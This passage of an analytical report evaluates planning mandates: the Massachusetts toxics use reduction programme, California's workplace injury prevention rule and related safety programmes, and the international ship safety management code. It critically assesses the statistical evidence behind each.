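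*Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey 2011) reports that, by the state's adjusted figures, use fell by 40% and on-site releases by 91% from 1990 to 2005. The later figures follow two baseline groups, one starting in 2000 and the other in 2007. Each group includes only the industries and chemicals that have been subject to reporting at the same threshold since its start year, so that rule changes don't look like changes in behaviour. The table gives MassDEP's results for both groups up to reporting year 2024.

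| Quantity | 2000–2024, adjusted for production | 2000–2024, unadjusted | 2007–2024, adjusted for production | 2007–2024, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | −80% | −68% | −71% | −53% |
| By-product | −77% | −64% | −59% | −33% |
| Shipped in products | −61% | −39% | −49% | −16% |
| On-site releases | −93% | −89% | −84% | −74% |
| Sent off site | −63% | −41% | −35% | +6% |

On-site releases fell the most in both groups. Plants can reduce these releases by capturing or treating waste, which is not the Act's main purpose. The by-product figures are a better test of source reduction, but they are more sensitive to the adjustment for production.

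### How the adjustment works

A factory that makes more goods will usually use more chemicals, even if it is becoming more efficient. Each facility therefore reports the ratio of this year's production to last year's, and the state divides the reported quantities by that ratio. In MassDEP's example, a plant makes 1,000 machine parts and generates 100 pounds of by-product in the first year, then makes 900 parts and generates 80 pounds in the second. The production ratio is 0.9, so the adjusted by-product is 80 ÷ 0.9, or about 89 pounds. By-product has fallen by 20%, but the state counts an 11% reduction because the plant also made less.

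Over longer periods, the state multiplies the yearly production ratios together. For the 2007 group, they imply that production grew by 63% by 2024. Actual by-product fell by a third, from 75.4 million pounds to 50.7 million. Adjusted for the growth in production, the 2024 figure is about 31 million pounds (50.7 million divided by 1.63), a fall of 59%. Waste sent off site rose by 6%, but after the same adjustment it fell by 35%.

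The unadjusted figure is useful because people who live near a plant are exposed to the actual pounds, whatever the plant produces. The adjusted figure is closer to what a planning law can influence, since the law doesn't require firms to make fewer goods, but its accuracy depends on the production index, which there are reasons to doubt.

Small errors in reported production growth compound. If plants overstated growth by one percentage point a year, production actually rose by about 38% over 17 years instead of 63%, and the production-adjusted fall in by-product was 51% instead of 59%. The production index also shows increases of 6% in 2008 and 2% in 2009, during a severe recession.

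A bigger problem is that the state's publications disagree about the same years. Massey, using figures the state had published by 2010, reports that use in the 2000 group fell by 37% between 2000 and 2008, or by 20% after adjustment for production, which implies that production fell by about a fifth. MassDEP's 2026 tables show production rising by 7% over the same period and use falling by 32%, or by 36% after adjustment. The unadjusted falls are similar, so a change in the list of chemicals is unlikely to explain the gap. The official estimate of the adjusted fall nearly doubled, mainly because the estimate of production changed.

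Whether the programme appears to have stalled also depends on the measure. In the 2007 group, actual by-product fell by only about 4% between 2009 and 2022, from 66.8 million pounds to 64.2 million, while adjusted by-product fell by 29%.

### What companies reported

The Toxics Use Reduction Institute paid the consultancy Abt Associates to produce the first full accounting. Currier and Van Atten (1997), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, estimated that the Act would cost $76.6 million from 1990 to 1997, in 1995 dollars. Fees came to $29.1 million, capital investment to $27.1 million, writing plans to $10.1 million and annual reports to $9.9 million. They set $88.2 million in lower operating costs at the plants and $2.3 million in federal grants against the total cost. They did not estimate the monetary value of better health.

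On these figures, the first round of plans cost about $10,000 per plant, and the investments more than paid for themselves, as one would expect if firms had overlooked profitable savings. But the savings figures come from a survey in which companies judged what was due to the Act. If they overstated their savings by a fifth, the measured costs would exceed the measured benefits.

Massey describes a later survey that Abt sent to all 561 facilities that had reported for 2006. Only 196 (35%) replied. Of those, 70% said they always or usually found new options when they wrote their first plan. Later plans were less productive, though nearly all respondents said they sometimes found something useful in them.

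The survey did not measure what share of planned options plants carried out, so the closest evidence is plants' own reports of what they had done. About 63% said they had often improved operation and maintenance to reduce toxics, and 46% said they had often replaced one input with another. About 39% reported at least one related capital investment since 2000, and a third of those investments cost under $10,000. These small projects are consistent with the idea that planning mostly uncovers cheap improvements. At one plant, shop-floor workers suggested replacing drums of caustic solution with a bulk tank, which saved $70,000 a year in materials and spared them from handling 2,500 drums.

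The share of respondents reporting financial savings fell from 67% in the 1997 evaluation to 41% in the later survey, and the share reporting better worker health and safety fell from 66% to 51%. The declines are consistent with plants having used up the easy gains, although the two surveys did not reach the same set of plants.

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The 41% that saved money were 81 plants, and if none of the plants that did not respond saved anything, the true share would be 14%. Respondents resembled the full group in size and in years under the programme, but managers who found planning worthwhile were probably more willing to answer questions about it. Respondents may also have described their plants too favourably. Only 9% said that management gave toxics projects a low priority, whereas 28% of the planners who work for several companies named this as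 an obstacle.

### Which part of the law did the work

O'Rourke and Lee (2004), in *Mandatory planning for environmental innovation*, credit the Act's success to the combination of the duty to plan, new forms of accountability, and better ways for firms to learn. They describe the resulting innovations as incremental. According to Massey, they also warned that without more public pressure the programme would probably plateau once the willing firms had innovated and the rest were filing plans without acting on them. Actual by-product was flat after 2009, which looks like that plateau, but the adjusted figures do not show the same pattern.

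Their explanation is plausible, but one state's experience can't show how much each part contributed. Every covered plant in Massachusetts had to report, pay and plan, and could ask for free advice. To separate the effects, a researcher would need plants that were subject to some of these parts and not others.

The delay before the first plans allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Plants began reporting for 1990 but did not have to finish a plan until July 1994. Figures in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of workshop papers, show that on-site releases in the industries and chemicals covered throughout the decade fell from about 21 million pounds in 1990 to under 12 million in 1993 and 5 million in 1999. More than half of the decade's decline therefore came before any plan was due. Similarly, about $37 million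 of the savings that Currier and Van Atten attribute to the Act, nearly half the total before discounting, came between 1990 and 1993.

Some companies may have started early because they knew they would have to plan. Reporting also required them to trace their chemicals, which is a large part of the analysis in a plan. Still, the timing makes it unlikely that finished plans were the main cause of the early improvement. Reporting, publicity, advice and trends outside the programme are all more likely causes.

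*The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction* (Reibstein, 2006) is the Office of Technical Assistance's evaluation of its own site visits. According to Massey's summary, visited companies reduced their toxics use by an average of 9% more after the visit than before it. This probably overstates the effect of the visits, because firms that invite an adviser in may already have decided to change something. But if advice has any effect, part of the improvement in the state's totals is due to advice rather than planning.

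The quality of planning also varied. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed planners (Massey also summarises these interviews) and found that some led real changes at their plants, while others resisted the whole idea. They blamed this variation on uneven effort by companies and the lack of clear state standards for a good plan.

### What would have happened anyway

Plant closures account for much of the fall in use. The chemical company Styrolution used more than a quarter of all the chemicals reported in 2007, excluding trade secrets, and stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. Removing exactly a quarter from the 2007 figure cuts the unadjusted fall in use from 53% to 37%, and the adjusted fall from 71% to 61%. Styrolution's actual share was larger, so the full correction would be too.

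The production adjustment does not solve this problem, because a plant that has closed no longer reports a production ratio. If two plants each use 100 tonnes and one closes while the other carries on as before, total use halves. The surviving plant reports a ratio of 1, so the adjusted total also halves, and the closure looks like a doubling of efficiency. Something like this seems to have happened in 2015, when use in the 2007 group fell by 26% but the production index fell by only 1%.

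Smaller closures continue. Of the 26 facilities that left the programme between 2023 and 2024, nine had closed, and MassDEP attributes a large drop in sulphuric acid by-product in 2024 mainly to a closure. Some of the lost production, and its waste, may have moved to other states or countries. The cost of complying with the Act may have hastened some closures, but the law was not meant to achieve reductions that way.

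Fung and O'Rourke report in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that TRI releases fell by 45% nationally between 1988 and 1995. On-site releases in Massachusetts fell by about 59% from 1990 to 1995, a larger drop over a shorter period. The two figures do not cover the same industries or chemicals, so the gap between them is not an estimate of the Act's effect. The comparison does suggest that much of the early decline would have happened without the Act, and that Massachusetts probably did somewhat better than average.

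Politics could explain some of that difference. In the same EPA volume, Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared 40 states and found that membership of conservation groups was the strongest predictor of how many plants were cutting releases. They found no clear link between that number and states' pollution prevention policies.

Several companies in the later survey also said they had cut their use of lead to comply with European Union limits on hazardous substances in electronics. One maker of audio and video equipment made the change because of the European rules and used its toxics plan to organise the work. The plan may have made the change cheaper or quicker, but it would be wrong to credit it with the whole reduction.

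### Chemicals that drop below the threshold

As in the TRI, a chemical that drops below a plant's reporting threshold disappears from the totals. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, just under the usual threshold of 10,000. Its releases have probably fallen by a little over 100 pounds, but the recorded fall is 2,000. Companies have a reason to get below the threshold, because they then no longer have to plan for the chemical and may pay a lower fee.

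Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that reporting thresholds could account for as much as 40% of the apparent fall in the state's toxic releases. An earlier version of her paper, in the EPA volume, explains the calculation. Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported a chemical one year but not the next in 3,758 cases. The state's form includes an optional question about the reason, which plants answered in about a third of these cases. Two-thirds of the answers were that the plant still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. Bennear used the answers to predict the reasons in the remaining cases, mainly from how close each plant had been to the threshold and how much it had released.

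She then estimated the missing releases in three ways. Counting them as zero, as the state does, gives a 76% fall in on-site releases from 1990 to 1999. The fall is 43% if every plant that dropped below the threshold kept releasing its last reported amount, and 68% if unreported releases declined at the same rate as reported ones.

The 40% figure is a worst case because it comes from the second assumption. Under the third, which seems more realistic, the threshold accounts for only about a tenth of the decline in on-site releases, but about a third of the decline when waste sent off site is included. When Bennear counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold, the maximum share was 15% to 17%. Even in the worst case, on-site releases fell by 43%, so the improvement was real, though its size is uncertain.

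The problem persists. Half of the 26 facilities that left the programme between 2023 and 2024 did so because their use had dropped below the thresholds. The same problem may also affect comparisons between states, since a planning law gives plants an extra reason to get under the thresholds, which could inflate the estimated 30% reduction.

Plants dropping below the reporting threshold matter much less for the figures on use. Bennear classed about 2,600 of the cases in the 1990s this way. If each still used as much as 10,000 pounds, the unreported use would total 26 million pounds, about 3% of the 864 million that plants reported in 1997. Closures and the production index are much larger sources of doubt about the fall in use.

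## Injury records: mandatory workplace safety programmes

All the plants in the Massachusetts programme had the same duties, so researchers cannot tell from its records which duty mattered. California's workplace safety rule makes the duties easier to compare, because inspectors record which part of the rule each employer has broken. Since 1991 the state has required every employer to write and run an injury prevention programme. The main evaluation found that injuries fell by more than 20% after inspectors cited employers for failing to train workers, investigate injuries or correct hazards. Injuries did not fall when inspectors cited an employer only for lacking a written programme. However, a second set of injury data showed no effect from either kind of citation, and very few workplaces received the kind that seemed to reduce injuries.

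### What the rule requires

California's governor shut down the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, in 1987 to save money, and voters restored it by referendum the following year. Soon afterwards the legislature required every employer to set up an Injury and Illness Prevention Program, as Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) recount in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*. The detailed rule took effect in July 1991.

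The City and County of San Francisco's *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a model for employers to copy, lists eight elements. The employer must name who is responsible, make sure workers follow safe practices, communicate with them about hazards, look for hazards, investigate accidents, correct what it finds, train people and keep records. The rule, as quoted in the Cal/OSHA Appeals Board's *BMC West*, requires the search for hazards to include scheduled inspections, starting when the employer first sets up the programme.

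This mandate requires firms to write a plan and carry it out. It applies alongside Cal/OSHA's prescriptive standards, such as those on machine guards. Many small employers lacked the expertise to write a programme, and in 1993 the legislature reduced paperwork for businesses with fewer than 20 employees and gave new businesses a year without penalties.

### Deaths across the state

In a study for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, Mendeloff's team found that California's record on workplace deaths did not improve relative to other states after 1991. It should have improved if the rule had made the state's workplaces much safer. RAND reported this result when it published the study in January 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

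Deaths are a sensible measure because they are harder to hide than injuries, and because California began a series of changes to its workers' compensation system in 1993, which can alter how many injuries workers report. But deaths are few. Suppose a state has 500 a year and a rule prevents 5% of them, or 25. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of that size by about 22 (the square root of 500). Averaging several years reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a recession or a shift between industries. The comparison is therefore better evidence against a large fall in deaths than against a small one, and the team gave it little weight.

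### Injury records before an inspection

Researchers know whether an employer complied with the rule only if an inspector has visited. The rest of the RAND study therefore compares inspected workplaces with each other. It covers manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. It leaves out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries, because the available injury data did not suit the analysis.

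If these programmes prevent injuries, employers that broke the rule should have had worse records before the inspector arrived. Mendeloff and colleagues checked this with three sources of data:

- The OSHA Data Initiative collected yearly injury rates, mostly from workplaces with more than 40 employees in manufacturing and a few other industries.
- The state's insurance rating bureau calculates a factor that raises or lowers a firm's premium according to its past claims. The team used this factor for firms with a single site.
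- The state's workers' compensation database holds the first report of each injury. Reporting is compulsory, but there was no penalty for failing to report, and the database has large gaps.

The OSHA and insurance data gave similar results. Employers cited for failing to train workers or investigate accidents had worse injury records than employers with no citation under the rule, while those cited only for lacking a written programme had better ones. The compensation database showed no significant difference.

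Surprisingly, employers without the required document were safer than those with it, so its absence was a poor sign of danger. Part of the explanation may be the kind of workplace, since inspectors mostly issued this citation on first visits to small, non-union workplaces. Inspectors may also be more inclined to cite missing paperwork when they find little else wrong.

### Injury records after a citation

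In a more direct test, the team compared the change in injury rates at workplaces that inspectors had cited, and that had presumably then complied, with the change at inspected workplaces that received no such citation.

In the OSHA data, the injury rate fell by more than 20% over the two years after a citation for failing to survey and correct hazards, investigate injuries, or train workers. This amounts to about one injury fewer a year at a workplace with 100 employees, Insurance Journal (2012) reported, and most estimates put the value of preventing a work injury at $15,000 to $50,000. The study found no effect after a citation only for lacking the document, which carried a $150 fine.

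The compensation database again showed no effect from either kind of citation. Patchy reporting in the database may have hidden a real effect. The effect may also be weaker in the smaller workplaces that the database covers and the OSHA data mostly miss. The insurance factor averages three years of claims, so it changes too slowly for this kind of test. The main result therefore appears in only one of the two data sets that could have shown it, the OSHA data, which rely on injury figures supplied by employers.

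The team found the most consistent results for citations about training. Employers who received them had worse records beforehand and improved afterwards. But Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* and concluded that training alone does not prevent accidents. These findings could both be true if untrained workers are a sign of a badly run plant. An inspector who notices them will probably also find unguarded machines, which the employer then has to fix. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to ordinary prescriptive standards.

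### Separating accident inspections from routine ones

Many inspections follow an accident, so regression to the mean could make them look effective. The RAND team therefore analysed inspections triggered by accidents separately.

Suppose every workplace averages 5 injuries per 100 workers a year, but the rate at those with a recent accident has temporarily risen to 8. After inspection, the rate at these workplaces falls to 5 if they were not cited and to 4 if they were. Comparing these two groups gives the correct estimate, that citations cut injuries by a fifth. If the researchers had instead compared the cited workplaces with routinely inspected ones, where the rate stayed at 5, citations would appear to have cut injuries by half, from 8 to 4.

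The team found that injuries fell in both groups after citations for specific duties. It also used the year before the inspection as its baseline, so the baseline excluded the accident that prompted the inspection.

These precautions do not remove the problem entirely, because employers cited for specific failings had worse records to begin with. If bad luck had raised their injury rate from a normal 5 to 6, a return to normal would be a fall of 17%, not far short of the measured effect. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Employers cited only for lacking a document had unusually good records, so if luck explained most of these differences, their injuries should have risen afterwards. The team found no such rise.

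Results from inspected workplaces may not apply to offices and shops, because Cal/OSHA chooses industries with many injuries, or workplaces where someone has complained or been hurt. It has also selected inspections at random, which gives a fairer comparison with uninspected firms but still measures only the effect of an inspection. Both RAND tests based on inspections leave out employers that read about the rule in 1991, wrote a good programme and were never inspected, although a planning mandate is supposed to work mainly through such employers. Only the comparison of states could have detected their progress, and it found no improvement.

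### How few workplaces the gains reached

Cal/OSHA inspected about 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000. Inspectors found a violation of the programme rule in about 25% of inspections. In about 20% of all inspections, the only violation was the missing document, which leaves about 5% with a citation for a specific duty.

That comes to 400 to 500 workplaces a year, or 0.06% to 0.07% of the total. Even if inspectors cited different workplaces each year, they would reach less than 1% in a decade. If each cited workplace had 100 employees and prevented one injury a year, there would be 400 to 500 fewer injuries a year in a state that now has nearly 20 million workers. Statewide figures would not show a change that small, so the lack of statewide improvement doesn't contradict the fall at cited workplaces.

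The number of visits has since declined. Cal/OSHA handled 15,780 complaints, accident reports and other cases in fiscal year 2024, and inspectors visited the site in about 40% of them, according to ISHN's *What happened to Cal/OSHA*. That is roughly 6,400 visits. If the 5% rate still held, about 320 workplaces would be cited for a specific duty.

Employers also had little reason to comply before an inspector came. First-time inspections found violations as often in 2007 as in 1993, according to Medical Xpress. Employers that had been cited once were much less likely to break the rule again. This suggests that the others could have complied but lacked information or didn't fear penalties.

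### Checking the document or the practice

Cal/OSHA's leaders told the RAND team that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written programme. The low number of citations for specific duties therefore doesn't mean that 95% of inspected employers were training workers and correcting hazards properly. Some probably had a programme on paper but didn't follow it, and the inspector never found out. This also makes the comparison between workplaces harder to interpret, because the group without citations must have included some employers that weren't complying. If those employers had the same failings as the cited ones and did not improve, the estimates still measure the effect of being cited.

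The RAND team recommended that inspectors keep looking for specific hazards and, when they find one, ask managers why the safety programme didn't prevent it. Inspectors can easily verify that a machine guard is missing, and asking why helps them test whether the employer's inspections and training work. Each visit would take longer, so the agency would make fewer visits with the same staff. British inspectors do something similar with the risk assessments that employers there must carry out.

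More than a decade later, the California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) found many of the same weaknesses. It examined 15 inspections that followed complaints. In seven, the inspector had cited no violation of the programme rule and the file contained no complete evaluation of the programme. One file on a worker's death included the employer's written programme but no sign that anyone had assessed it, although interview notes described unsafe use of equipment as "common practice". A few months later, Cal/OSHA cited the same employer under the programme rule after another death at a different site.

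Some managers told the auditors that inspectors do analyse the programmes but don't write the analysis down. Staffing was also a constraint, since 32% of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant in 2023–24. In April 2026 the agency revised its procedures to require inspectors to document both the written programme and how the employer carries it out, and the California State Auditor rated its recommendation for this change fully implemented. That rating confirms only that the procedure exists. Injury data from the next few years will be needed to show whether more inspectors check how employers carry out their programmes and whether that makes workplaces safer.

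### Other states and Norway

Other US states require safety programmes, joint worker-manager committees, or both. Estimates of these laws' effects vary widely. OSHA calculated in 1998 that injury rates had fallen by an average of 18% in states with programme mandates, but it had not controlled for other causes. Smitha and colleagues tried to control for them in 2001 and estimated a fall of 4% to 13%. LaTourrette and Mendeloff of RAND objected that this result depended heavily on a few states. They also doubted the model because it implied that more generous compensation for injured workers led to fewer reported injuries, when one would expect the opposite.

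Regression to the mean is another concern, since legislators may act after an unusually bad year.

A larger estimate comes from the building trades. Hamideh, Blatter and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction*, followed injury rates among plumbing, painting, electrical and roofing contractors in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. The long period reduces the risk that one bad year distorts the result. They found that where few construction workers belonged to unions, mandatory programmes cut total injuries by 32% and injuries causing lost workdays by 38%. The effect shrank as union membership rose. They attribute this to unionised contractors already having joint training in many of the same practices, so that a mandate adds less.

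That explanation makes sense, and a law should do most for firms that previously did least, but 32% seems too large to be the effect of the mandates alone. OSHA, which favoured a national rule, expected universal adoption to cut injuries by about 12% overall, and by 15% to 35% at employers that newly adopted a programme. A 32% fall across all non-union contractors would require nearly every one of them to have gone from no programme to a good one. That is hard to believe given California's inspection records, although the RAND injury analysis did not cover construction.

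Changes in reporting may account for part of the fall. Hamideh and colleagues could not observe under-reporting directly, so they used rough proxies, including workers' compensation premiums and the share of Hispanic workers. They found that serious injuries fell more than mild ones. Hiding injuries would probably produce the opposite pattern, because a broken leg is harder to hide than a cut. But a firm can also bring an injured roofer back to answer the phone, so that the injury is recorded as light duty instead of lost workdays. Recorded injuries would then become milder even if the work were no safer. This reclassification would not explain the fall in total injuries.

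Norway has required most employers to run a similar system, known as internal control, since 1992. The duty applied across the whole country, so researchers have no comparable group of unregulated Norwegian firms, and estimates of its effect must rely on trends over time or on differences in how well firms complied.

Across workplace safety more broadly, Dyreborg and colleagues found that legislation and enforcement help prevent accidents, but less than engineering changes such as removing a hazard or fitting a guard that works regardless of what workers choose to do. They found too little evidence to judge audits and certification systems. A modest effect can still prevent many injuries when a law covers millions of workers, provided employers carry it out.

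### Firms that volunteer

Employers often join voluntary programmes in return for lower insurance premiums. The results of these programmes are also modest, although one might expect employers who choose to take part to do better than those required to.

Pennsylvania certifies workplace safety committees. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at other firms. Among participants, however, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly. As in California, formal participation had no visible effect, but carrying out the duties was associated with fewer injuries. Firms that comply well are probably better managed in other ways, so the committees may not explain all of the difference.

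The most careful recent study of a voluntary programme covers one that Ontario's public workers' compensation insurer launched in November 2019. Participating firms choose safety topics, draw up an action plan and have up to a year to complete it, and they can earn premium rebates. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 1,680 participating firms one to one with firms that never joined, based on size, industry and past claims. It compared changes in injuries from the three years before joining to up to four years after.

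The study reports a ratio of rates,

IRR = (participants' rate after ÷ before) ÷ (other firms' rate after ÷ before)

If injuries rise from 20 to 22.5 per 1,000 workers at participating firms and from 20 to 25 at the others, the ratio is 1.125 ÷ 1.25, or 0.90. This counts as a 10% reduction even though injuries rose in both groups.

The team found no clear effect when it counted all injuries that caused lost work time. The pandemic had begun a few months after the launch, and COVID-19 claims dominated the figures. The table leaves those claims out.

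| Participating firms | Change in lost-time injuries relative to matched firms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by March 2020 | −9% | −16% to 0% |
| Joined April 2020 to March 2021 | −11% | −18% to −2% |
| Manufacturing | −19% | −32% to −4% |
| Services | −9% | −19% to +2% |
| Construction | −9% | −24% to +9% |
| Health care | +11% | −5% to +29% |
| 100 or more employees | −8% | −15% to −1% |

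The effect in manufacturing grew from 8% in the first year to 26% in the fourth, as one would expect if firms take time to change how they work. By contrast, researchers suspect that the effect of pollution planning laws fades. Firms that completed at least one action plan had 9% fewer injuries than the firms they were matched with. There was some sign of benefit among firms new to such programmes but none among firms that had been through an earlier one, which fits the idea that programmes are most helpful to employers who had previously done the least about safety.

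Matching firms on size and industry does not control for how much their managers care about safety. Sivaraj and colleagues acknowledge that firms that join may already have more resources and a stronger commitment to safety. The comparison firms had still not joined by the end of 2024, so they may include a disproportionate number of the least interested firms. Participants may also have become better at finding light duties for injured workers, which reduces lost-time claims without preventing the injury.

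These biases would all make the programme look more effective than it is, so a fall of about 10% is probably too high an estimate for firms like these. Employers who join only because the law requires it might gain more, if their safety is worse to begin with, or less, if they do the minimum. The California citations suggest that both happen. Reluctant employers did improve when an inspector found a specific failing, but an order to produce the missing document made no measurable difference.

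## Accident counts before and after: the International Safety Management Code for ships

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code is a planning mandate that, since 2002, has required nearly every large ship that trades internationally to have a certificate for its safety management system. Ships are checked much more regularly than the workplaces Cal/OSHA oversees, only about 1% of which its inspectors visit each year. Far fewer ships have sunk since the Code took effect, but researchers disagree about whether the Code is one of the reasons. A worldwide study found that accidents fell by about 20% to 30% when the Code came in. Korean records show no significant improvement, and on Norwegian passenger ships injuries have fallen while ship accidents have risen. None of these studies has a good comparison group, although the Code's two-stage introduction could provide one.

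### What a shipping company must do

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in 1993 after disasters such as the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. The capsizing killed 193 people, and investigators blamed it partly on managers ashore.

The Code requires a shipping company to identify the risks to its ships and crews and set up safeguards against them. The company must write procedures for important operations, maintenance and emergencies, define the captain's authority, and name someone ashore whom crews can contact about safety. It must also analyse its accidents and audit its own system. The Code leaves the content of the procedures to the company. For example, it says a ship must be "appropriately manned" but doesn't set a crew size.

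The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has to enforce the Code. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024) explains that most flag states delegate the audits to other organisations, usually classification societies, which also inspect hulls and engines. The auditors issue one certificate to the company and another to each ship. Both last up to five years, and in that time the auditors return to the company every year and to each ship at least once. Inspectors in foreign ports can also board a ship and detain it if they find serious failings.

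These audits may not reveal much about the quality of a company's plans. Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik interviewed Norwegian regulators for *One size fits all?* (2017) and learned that auditors check whether a company has a system and follows it, not whether the system is good. Auditors also seem to differ in strictness. In the IMO study's data for 2019–2023, one organisation found breaches of the Code in about 9% of its audits and another in 45% to 50%.

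The Code became compulsory on 1 July 1998 for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers (ships that carry loose cargo such as grain or ore). Container ships, general cargo ships and most other types had to comply from 1 July 2002. Cargo ships below 500 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) are exempt.

### Why fewer ships sink while reported accidents rise

The world fleet lost about 200 ships a year in the early 1990s and 26 in 2023, according to the IMO study. But reported serious accidents to ships rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023.

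The number of ships lost each year is the number of ships, times accidents per ship, times the share of accidents that destroy the ship. Suppose a fleet of 50,000 ships has 5 accidents per 100 ships a year, and 4% of accidents destroy the ship. That makes 2,500 accidents and 100 losses. If the fleet grows to 60,000, the accident rate falls to 4.5 per 100 ships and only 1% of accidents destroy the ship, there will be 2,700 accidents and 27 losses. Accidents have risen by 8% even though each ship has fewer of them, and losses have fallen by 73%, mostly because a smaller share of accidents destroy the ship.

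Ship losses are a poor measure of whether the Code prevents accidents, because they also depend on whether ships survive the accidents they have. The emergency drills that the Code requires could improve survival, but so could stronger hulls and quicker rescue. *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) cites industry figures in which losses fell by 56% between 2012 and 2020 while accidents per ship barely changed.

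Changes in reporting affect the accident figures too. Flag states have had to report accidents to the IMO only since 2010. The Code requires crews to report accidents to their company, so it may raise the recorded number while the true number falls. Total losses are harder to conceal but much rarer.

### Human error on Greek ships

Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, studied 268 accidents to Greek-flagged ships worldwide between 1993 and 2006, all serious enough for a formal coast guard investigation. An accident counted as human-caused if the investigators held someone such as the captain, an engineer or a pilot ultimately responsible. The others were chance events or had no identified cause. The human-caused share fell from 63.9% before the Code to 51.7% afterwards.

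The human-caused share of accidents could fall just because other accidents became more common. The percentages correspond to 76 human-caused accidents and 43 others before the Code, and 77 and 72 afterwards. If the dividing line is July 1998, the second period is about three years longer than the first, and human-caused accidents fell from about 14 a year to 9, while the others rose slightly, from about 8 to 8.5.

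The other accidents serve as a rough comparison group, because a larger fleet or busier seas should increase both kinds. Relative to them, human-caused accidents fell by about 39%. But the comparison doesn't account for other changes specific to human error, such as the stricter international rules on crew training that took effect in February 1997, or a change in how readily investigators blamed the captain. The result is also statistically fragile, because the reported p-value of 0.045 would have risen above the usual threshold of 0.05 if investigators had classed one more of the later accidents as human-caused.

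Nearly all the improvement was on tankers and ferries that carry vehicles, where the human-caused share of accidents fell from 84% to 55%. On other ships it stayed at 49%. Tankers and ferries were among the first ships to come under the Code, which seems to support a real effect. But bulk carriers also came under it early, and they are in the group that did not improve. The statistical method also singled out tankers and ferries because their share was unusually high before the Code, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean.

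Tzannatos and Kokotos also report large falls in the share of accidents caused by humans, both in open water and in restricted waters such as ports and straits. These figures compare tankers and ferries before the Code with all ships afterwards, so they are not evidence that the share fell in either type of water.

### Korea's merchant and fishing fleets

Mok and colleagues used a longer record, 32 years of accidents in Korean waters, and divided it into four eight-year periods. They weighted the figures to make the periods comparable. Merchant ships averaged 143 accidents a year in 1989–1996, 133 in 1997–2004, 124 in 2005–2012 and 127 in 2013–2020. They found no statistically significant difference between the periods.

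The Code may still have had an effect. The average fell by 11% between the first period and the last, but the yearly counts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 23 in the second period, so a test on so few years could easily miss a real improvement of 10%. Korea also brought its domestic merchant ships under the Code only between 2002 and 2004, so many ships in the second period were not yet subject to it.

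Fishing vessels, which the Code does not cover, provide a comparison group. Mok and colleagues found that the merchant fleet's accident record developed significantly better than the fishing fleet's, and concluded that the Code had helped. They cite an earlier Korean study by Noh and Kim, which compared ships covered by the Code with ships outside it and found that accidents among the covered ships fell by 12.1% over the first seven years.

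Fishing boats aren't a close match for cargo ships, though, since they do different work and the Korean fishing industry was changing for unrelated reasons. The statistical test also overstates how certain the difference is. The team ranked the years in each period from worst to best, then compared years of the same rank. Ranking removes much of the random variation, so the eight comparisons look more consistent than they are.

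The Korean trend also depends heavily on which accidents are counted. Less serious accidents to merchant ships rose 58%, from 665 in 2005–2012 to 1,051 in 2013–2020, while serious and very serious ones declined. Better reporting of minor accidents would produce this pattern, although the team does not establish the cause. The world figures, in which the team found a continual decline, leave out less serious accidents, so better reporting would also help explain why Korea compares badly with the world fleet. The world figures also start only in 1997, too late to show accident rates before the Code.

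### Fifty thousand accidents worldwide

*Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution* (Knapp and Franses, 2009) is the largest study. It uses 50,367 casualties from 1977 to 2007 to calculate the number per ship for each month. For each major rule, the regressions include an indicator that switches from 0 to 1 when the rule takes effect. They also allow for the season, shipping companies' earnings, port inspections, and accidents in the previous two months.

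When the Code took effect, very serious and serious casualties each fell by about 21%, and less serious ones by about 30%. (These percentages are converted from log coefficients of −0.239, −0.240 and −0.358.) All three falls are statistically significant. The implied long-run falls are larger, at 37% to 56%, because each month's accidents in the model depend partly on those of earlier months. Those figures seem too large for one management rule, especially one that many companies followed only on paper. The estimates probably also include the effects of other improvements from the same years.

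The results by ship type are weaker. The table converts the coefficients to percentages and gives approximate 95% ranges based on their standard errors.

| Ship type | Code compulsory from | Change in casualties | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk carriers | July 1998 | −32% | −55% to +1% |
| Tankers | July 1998 | −14% | −32% to +10% |
| Passenger ships | July 1998 | +17% | −26% to +85% |
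| General cargo ships | July 2002 | −11% | −23% to +2% |
| Container ships | July 2002 | −15% | −38% to +18% |

Every range includes zero, though only just for bulk carriers and general cargo ships. The pattern is roughly the opposite of the Greek one, where tankers and ferries improved and other ships did not. The two studies measure different things, and the Code could have reduced human error on tankers without much reducing their total accidents. In a separate model, Knapp and Franses found far fewer fires and explosions on tankers after the Code. But if the Code had a large and general effect, the two studies should show improvement in more of the same ship types.

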